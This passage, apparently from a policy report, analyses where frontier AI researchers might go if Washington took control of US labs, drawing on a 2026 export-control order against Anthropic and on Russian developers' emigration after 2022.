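Under all-lab control, researchers could not avoid the government by moving to the same offices, because those offices belong to the companies it had taken over. Washington has already shown that it will enforce its rules on allies. When it restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, White House officials said there was "zero chance" of a British exemption (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). The British government might resist a takeover of DeepMind, since its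 national security law lets ministers review and block some changes of control at AI companies, but it could do much less about models and computers in the United States.

DeepMind's London researchers already live abroad, so they could quit a government-controlled lab without emigrating, which complicates any count of departures. A rule that only US citizens could work at the lab would exclude all the non-Americans among them, and most would presumably look for work in London first. A takeover of DeepMind could therefore give British start-ups many experienced researchers to hire, even if nobody left California.

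### Labs outside American ownership

Researchers who wanted to work outside US control would have far fewer employers to choose from. London has David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence. Paris has Mistral, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded, and AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. Toronto has Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

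Researchers of that standing can attract others, but even a billion dollars is small compared with what the leading American labs spend. Mistral is among the first nine companies to receive money from the EU's Scaleup Europe Fund, according to Tech.eu's *Choose Europe* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, acknowledged that too many founders still go to the United States for capital. If Washington took over every American frontier lab, some of that capital might move to Europe, because investors would have fewer American labs to back.

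Pay could still be a problem. Labs compete for researchers partly by giving them stock, and campaigners say that changes to a proposed EU-wide type of company would restrict employee stock options. In Britain, start-ups also have to compete with the American labs' expanding London offices (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). That competition would probably ease if the US government controlled those labs and froze their hiring.

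Governments offer some jobs directly. Britain plans a state-backed AI research lab with a budget of £40 million (about $53 million), not much more than the $44 million in stock that the average Anthropic employee held when the company listed. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, seems a better match for people who resigned on principle. It has already hired senior people from OpenAI and DeepMind, though it relies on labs for access to their unreleased models.

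### Switzerland, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf

Nobody seems to have counted how many frontier-lab researchers have moved to these countries, so each has to be judged mainly by its employers. Switzerland was a popular choice in the 2019 survey of AI researchers, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all had offices in Zurich. Swiss institutions can also host ERC grants, and 36 of the latest Starting Grants went there. But Switzerland caps permits for workers from outside Europe, and the American labs in Zurich would fall under the same US government control as those in London.

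Japan has Sakana AI, which former Google researchers founded in Tokyo. Singapore has a national AI program and some companies with large Chinese staffs, including MiroMind. Either country might suit a Chinese researcher who wanted to be near family without accepting Beijing's travel restrictions. But both came well behind Britain and Canada in the 2019 survey, and neither has a private lab that competes with the leading American ones.

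The United Arab Emirates attracted nearly 194,000 skilled workers in 2025 and is catching up with Britain as a destination for AI workers, according to BCG. Few of those skilled workers would qualify for a job at a frontier lab. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia can offer high salaries, low taxes and state money for data centers, but both countries rely on American chips, and the US government decides whether to license the sales. A researcher who left to escape that government's control would still depend on it for chips, and would also have to weigh the risks of the Iran war.

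### Could an ally take a whole lab?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led some Europeans to suggest that the company move to Europe. In March 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that this was impossible in the near term because a lab needs enormous computing power and access to American investors. Anthropic was getting about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, while the EU's public AI computing network had roughly 57,000 AI chips.

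Anthropic therefore had more than 17 times as many chips from one supplier as Europe had in its public network. The comparison is rough, since chips differ in power and the European figure leaves out private data centers. But even if it overstates the gap fivefold, Anthropic's order would still be more than three times the size of the public network. Leicht also doubts that Anthropic could move its headquarters abroad and keep using its computers in America, because the US government could restrict exports of the chips and remote access to them.

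European plans have advanced slowly since then. The Commission wants to build AI "gigafactories", data centers that it has said should each hold about 100,000 advanced chips. A single gigafactory would nearly triple the public network that Leicht describes, but he expected none to operate before 2028. On December 3, 2026, Bavaria's premier was still lobbying the Commission to put one in his state, according to Reuters.

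Private companies are moving faster, but largely for American customers. The British computing company Nscale was in talks in October about a second deal with Anthropic worth $45 billion (Koopman, 2026, *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback*). European companies can take part in projects on this scale, but Anthropic would use the chips, so a researcher who left it for a European lab wouldn't benefit.

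Leicht thinks allies could instead attract a sizable minority of American labs' computing, business and staff. He suggests they offer government contracts, faster planning permission, investment from pension funds and copyright rules as permissive as America's. In return, a host country would gain some leverage, because its government could shut down a lab's local data center if the lab stopped serving customers there.

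Leicht also warned against making a public offer, which Anthropic would have to reject loudly to avoid angering Washington. Britain's approach became public anyway. London's mayor wrote to Anthropic's chief executive inviting the company to move there, and in April the Financial Times reported that officials were proposing a larger office and a joint London and US stock listing. Anthropic announced its bigger London office soon afterward. The expansion fits Leicht's prediction that a lab might move part of its work, although Anthropic may have already planned it.

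After a takeover, the staff of a lab's large foreign branch could form a new company. If several hundred Anthropic researchers worked in London, the British government could encourage them to form one there by offering visas and money. They would already know each other and have homes there, so the company would avoid much of the difficulty of recruiting a team one person at a time. They would still have to leave behind the lab's models and trade secrets, and find chips.

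### Does the shortage of chips deter individuals?

Leicht's argument is about companies, and nobody seems to have tested whether it also applies to individual researchers. A company that moves has to replace all its computing power, while a researcher only needs an employer with enough for the work they want to do, and that employer's chips can be in another country.

The gap in chips per researcher can be much smaller than the gap in total chips. Suppose a European lab has 10,000 chips and 100 researchers, or 100 chips per researcher. If Anthropic has 2,000 researchers and uses half of its million Amazon chips for research, it has 250 per researcher. Anthropic would then have 100 times as many chips in total, but only two and a half times as many research chips per researcher. Someone who spends most of the week on small experiments might lose little by moving.

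The European lab would still be unable to train the largest models, because a lab with 10,000 chips cannot do a training run that needs 200,000 at once, however few people share them. Specialists in training at that scale would therefore lose much more by moving than people who study how models work, test them for safety or design new learning methods.

Researchers' moves so far suggest that access to chips is one of several factors in where they go. Silver and LeCun founded labs in Europe, but both had unusual ideas to pursue and could raise large sums. Some Chinese researchers have returned home despite the shortage of advanced chips there, usually for senior jobs or their families. MiroMind's staff, however, went to Japan and Singapore to get computing power. These groups are all small and unrepresentative, and most of these researchers could have worked at a private American lab.

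If the government controlled every American frontier lab, researchers would have to give up either their computing power or their independence. Europe's shortage of chips would also limit the number of frontier jobs there. If ten labs outside US ownership each hired 50 people, they would fill only 500 jobs, fewer than the number of technical staff at Anthropic. Researchers determined to work on the largest models would have to stay in the government's labs or consider China.

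## When governments tightened control suddenly

Two governments recently gave technical staff a sudden reason to consider leaving. US officials cut Anthropic off from federal work in early 2026, and in June they barred its foreign employees from its newest models. Many software developers left Russia within months of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both cases show how quickly people leave and what determines where they go, though neither government nationalized an AI lab.

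### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The following February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose the contract, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

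On March 5 Anthropic confirmed that the Pentagon had officially labeled it a supply-chain risk. Rahman reports that no other American company had ever publicly received that label. The label stopped defense contractors from using Claude on government contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", but in April an appeals court denied a motion from Anthropic.

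Anthropic lost a customer in the dispute, but its researchers kept their colleagues, their stock and their say over what they worked on. The dispute therefore tested whether people would leave an employer in conflict with the government, which is a much milder situation than the government becoming the new owner.

### Eighteen days in June

Before officials acted against Anthropic, they had suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, according to a report by The Information cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). They left the idea out of an executive order in early June after the industry objected. The ban would have been close to citizens-only control across every lab.

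On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department took similar action on two models at one company. The table draws on a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Effect on Anthropic's foreign staff |
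|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Issued an executive order on advanced AI, without the proposed ban | None |
| June 12 | Required a license before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Lost both models |
| June 26 | Exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, and approved organizations, for Mythos 5 | Could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5 |
| June 30 | Dropped the license requirement for both models | Could use both |

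Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told The Irish Times that it had 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Foreign staff kept their jobs but lost access to two finished products, one of which had gone on sale that week.

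Moving to one of Anthropic's foreign offices wouldn't have helped researchers avoid the order. The New York Times called it "unusually expansive" because it could cover employees in Canada and Britain, DW reports. The ban didn't apply to Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founder who had joined Anthropic in May, because he has a green card, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, despite a rumor that he couldn't use the company's models. If a future rule also exempted permanent residents, a lab with a mostly foreign-born research team could still keep many of its researchers.

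The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and its order covered Anthropic's employees as well as its customers. The government doesn't seem to have been worried about the staff in particular, which may be why they got Mythos 5 back before most outside users did. An order prompted by suspected spying would probably be harder to reverse.

The reversal also applied only to those two models, and Just Security warns that any lab could receive a similar letter about a future one. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited two weeks of work with Anthropic for the change. In October, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line and mentioned past limits on foreign nationals using a technology (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls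 can keep AI labs in line*).

### What Anthropic's staff did

No public report names an Anthropic employee who resigned or moved abroad because of the order. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which summarizes reporting by The New York Times, describes panic in internal discussions and explanations from management that kept changing. It quotes one employee asking, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?" but doesn't mention anyone leaving.

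Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China, Kahn reports. There is no sign so far that many did. Tian Yonglong, who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, joined Tencent in July, but his move alone doesn't show that the order caused it, and talks about such a senior job had probably begun before the order.

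Journalists would have noticed a mass walkout, so the lack of reported departures rules one out, but a small increase in departures could have gone unreported. Anthropic probably had about 4,700 employees in June, if it hired at a steady pace between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At the 11% yearly exit rate estimated from its 2025 retention figures, about 25 would have left during those 18 days anyway (4,700 × 0.11 × 18 ÷ 365), so ten more would have been easy to miss. Others may have started looking in June and left in the autumn, when nobody would have connected their departure with the order.

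Eighteen days is also too short for most people to find a job in another country, let alone move a family there. Anthropic challenged the order from the start and called it a misunderstanding. It had also already filed for a stock market listing. Someone who resigned in the first week would have given up unvested stock over a problem their employer expected to fix.

The staff could also have moved to a rival, since the order didn't cover OpenAI's or Google's models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes speculation that officials were singling out Anthropic. Staff had a reason to prefer OpenAI if they believed this, but not if they thought the order was the start of a general policy. OpenAI's own leaders weren't sure. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI's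 chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, but that much about the situation was still unknown.

A few employees may have approved of the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, speculated that people at Anthropic who worry about AI's dangers might welcome an order that slowed development. Ball strongly opposed the order and offered no evidence about what staff thought, but the idea is plausible because many lab employees signed the July petition on pacing AI.

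### Did the fight help Anthropic recruit?

Semafor writes, without giving figures, that most of Anthropic's conflicts with the White House, including the one over its refusal on autonomous weapons, have strengthened its reputation among the engineers it wants to hire. Anthropic kept attracting well-known people. Karpathy joined about two months after the supply-chain designation, and John Jumper came from Google DeepMind in June.

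But Anthropic was already ahead of its rivals in SignalFire's 2025 figures, months before the Pentagon's ultimatum. It did so without matching Meta's largest pay offers, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Meta was trying to buy something money can't buy, commitment to a mission. The approaching share listing gave people another reason to join in 2026. The conflict probably didn't noticeably hurt recruitment and may have helped it.

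If the dispute did help Anthropic recruit, that was because the company had refused the government's demands. A lab under government control couldn't refuse, so if the government controlled only one lab, this advantage would pass to any rival that still could. Recruitment since February could also make a takeover of Anthropic more disruptive. The company added about 200 employees a month, so about 1,400 people joined between March and September, after the refusal had become front-page news. Many presumably approved of the refusal, or at least didn't mind it, and they might be quicker to resign if the government took control.

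### Barring foreign staff or vetting them

A complete ban on foreign staff would hurt the labs so badly that officials might not keep it for long. A lab that lost a large part of its research team overnight might have to stop training its next model, which the government would also want. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* goes further, arguing that because so many foreigners work on frontier models, applying the June rule to every lab might make it illegal to develop them at all. This is an exaggeration, since US citizens and permanent residents could carry on.

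The alternative is to vet people individually. A week before the order against Anthropic, a national security memorandum had told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one form of assistance. Just Security proposes a system in which the depth of the check depends on what an employee could do:

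- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, would also answer questions about their travel, business ties and contacts abroad.
- The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or switch off its safeguards would face checks like those for a security clearance.

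Vetting foreign nationals instead of banning them could greatly reduce forced departures. Suppose a lab employs 400 foreign nationals without green cards. A ban would exclude all 400, but vetting that rejected 5% would exclude only 20. Others might resign rather than hand over their financial records or be monitored continuously, but they would be choosing to leave and would have time to find another American job first.

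California law is an obstacle to counterintelligence investigations of lab staff. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must tell that person what the inquiry covers and let them request the report, and a counterintelligence investigator wouldn't want to do either. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's rules for a small set of jobs.

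Vetting would help Chinese researchers least. Export rules let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a license, but no comparable exception covers China. The separate rules for military technology set a policy of refusing licenses for Chinese nationals. According to Just Security, labs would have to keep some employees away from work such as testing models for weapons-related knowledge, but not from frontier models in general.

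In January 2026, eleven senators urged the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the US national laboratories. They argued that vetting isn't enough because Chinese law obliges citizens to help their country's intelligence services, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). If the government moved frontier research to a national laboratory, such a ban would automatically apply there.

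A rule aimed only at Chinese citizens would exclude far fewer people than one aimed at all foreigners. But a much larger share of those excluded would probably move to China, because the group would no longer include Canadians, Indians and Europeans with homes elsewhere. The number of researchers who ended up in Chinese labs might be almost the same under both rules.

### Russian developers after the invasion

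Russia is an example of pressure that lasted longer than 18 days. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) started with the locations that very active software developers listed on GitHub in February 2021, a year before Russia invaded Ukraine. Wachs looked up the developers in Russia again in June and November 2022, and compared them with developers from similar countries in the region that weren't directly involved in the war.

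By November, 11.1% of the Russian group listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of the comparison group. The difference of 8.3 percentage points is a rough estimate of the share who left because of the war and its aftermath. Although the comparison covers 21 months, most of the extra moves probably happened in the nine months after the invasion. At a lab with 1,000 researchers, the same difference would mean 83 additional emigrants.

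The true figure could be much higher than 11.1%, because another 13.2% of the Russian developers had removed or obscured their location. If all of them had left too, the total would be 24.3%. Some had surely stayed, though, and might have hidden their location to avoid trouble with foreign clients. Those who left might have been hiding it from an employer or the authorities at home.

Official figures roughly agree with the lower estimate. In December 2022 Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had gone abroad and not returned, and that around 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. Shadayev had reason to play down the loss, but his statement shows that people can leave a country without leaving their employer. A frontier lab under government control would be very unlikely to let people work from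 abroad, so American researchers would have to give up their jobs to leave. Some would stay for that reason, but the lab would lose all the work of those who left.

Wachs also found that developers who left were significantly more active than those who stayed, and more central in their collaboration network. The same could easily happen at a lab, because its best-connected researchers have the most job offers.

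In March 2022 the Russian government tried to keep these people by offering IT workers a deferral from military service and cheap mortgages, and by giving their employers tax breaks. Many left anyway, and another rush for the borders followed in September, when President Putin announced a partial mobilization. Officials exempted many IT specialists from that too, but people evidently didn't trust the exemption to last. Researchers might similarly distrust an American promise to protect their pay or visas if the government had just broken with precedent to take over their employer.

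### Where the Russians went, and why

Some of the largest effects were in small nearby countries. Wachs estimated that arrivals from Russia increased the number of software developers by 94% in Georgia, 60% in Cyprus and 42% in Armenia. These percentages are relative to the number of developers already in each country, so they don't show which country received the most people.

Georgia and Armenia were easy for Russians to enter. Georgia let them stay for a year without a visa, and Armenia for 180 days. They could also work in Armenia without a permit because Armenia and Russia both belong to the Eurasian Economic Union. Flights from Russia to the European Union had stopped within days of the invasion, and in September the EU made its visas slower and more expensive for Russians to get. Many people in Armenia speak Russian, as do many older Georgians, so newcomers could rent a flat or open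 a bank account without learning a new language.

Cyprus was different because Russians needed a visa to go there. But many technology and gaming companies founded by Russian speakers already had offices there, taxes were low, and foreign companies could quickly get work permits for their staff. Employers could take people to countries they would have struggled to enter alone. JetBrains, a Czech company that makes tools for programmers, closed its large Russian operation and moved many of the staff to its offices in other countries. Deutsche Bank moved hundreds of its Russian technology staff to Berlin.

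Many people treated the first country as a stopover and later moved on to the EU, Serbia or Israel, or returned to Russia when their savings ran out or the danger of mobilization seemed to pass. A count taken in Georgia in late 2022 would therefore have been a poor guide to where Russian developers were working two years later.

### How part of Yandex left

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, ran the country's leading search engine and its biggest taxi service. Most of its staff lived in Russia, but its parent company was registered in the Netherlands and listed on the Nasdaq. Since 2019, a foundation with ties to the Russian state had held a special share that let it block important decisions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex's stock, and the EU imposed sanctions on its founder, Arkady Volozh, who resigned as chief executive.

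The Dutch parent spent more than two years negotiating its exit from Russia. In July 2024 it finished selling the Russian business to Russian investors for about $5 billion, after a compulsory discount of at least half. It kept a cloud computing business, three smaller companies, a data center in Finland and about 1,300 employees, including many engineers who had left Russia. It renamed itself Nebius, with headquarters in Amsterdam, and began renting AI chips to other companies. In September 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft.

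Nebius shows that a technical team can leave a country whose government is tightening control and do well. But only about one in twenty of Yandex's employees went with it, and the search engine and taxi business stayed in Russia. The part that left also had a foreign parent, a data center outside Russia and permission from the Russian government, which cared more about keeping the domestic business than about stopping the engineers from leaving.

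An American frontier lab would have only one of those advantages, some staff abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, and a government taking control would want to keep their models. DeepMind's London office is a little like Nebius, since hundreds of researchers already live outside the United States, but its parent company is American.

### How far the comparisons reach

The June order resembled a very weak form of citizens-only control at a single lab. It was brief, it covered two models, and foreign researchers could keep working and stay in the country. The lack of reported departures is therefore weak evidence of how researchers would respond to a permanent ban. It is better evidence of how they would respond to control of one lab, because staff waited to see what would happen even when the government openly attacked their lab and its rivals were hiring.

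Russia's case is closer to a government takeover of every lab, because changing jobs within the country didn't help anyone escape the war or the draft. But sanctions also cut Russians off from foreign customers and payment systems, and men of military age could be sent to the front. American citizens at a nationalized lab would face nothing similar, so the share who emigrated would probably be smaller than the extra 8% or so in Russia. It could still be higher, because lab researchers are far richer than most Russian developers and more countries would welcome them. This estimate doesn't apply to foreign researchers who lost both their job and their visa.

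The reasons for choosing a destination should apply to AI researchers better than the numbers do. Americans can visit Britain, Canada and most of the EU without a visa, but they can't start work on arrival, as Russians could in Armenia. They would generally first need a job offer or a visa such as Britain's Global Talent visa, so fewer would leave in the first month. Language favors Britain and Canada for them and for most of their foreign colleagues.

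Foreign researchers with a deadline to leave would have to go wherever they could enter at once. Chinese citizens can visit Singapore for 30 days without a visa, long enough to interview for a job but not to start one. Many Indians might go home first and move on later, because they need a visa for Britain, Canada and the EU. An early count of returning Chinese and Indian researchers could therefore greatly overstate how many had gone home for good.

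Employers could change this by moving people in groups, as JetBrains and Deutsche Bank did. If the US government controlled one lab, a private rival could offer that lab's foreign staff jobs in London or Zurich while lawyers sorted out their American visas. Under citizens-only control, a rule like the June order would cover those offices too. Researchers would then need an employer outside US control. Few such employers could arrange visas, homes and enough chips for fifty people in a month, though a large Chinese technology company could.
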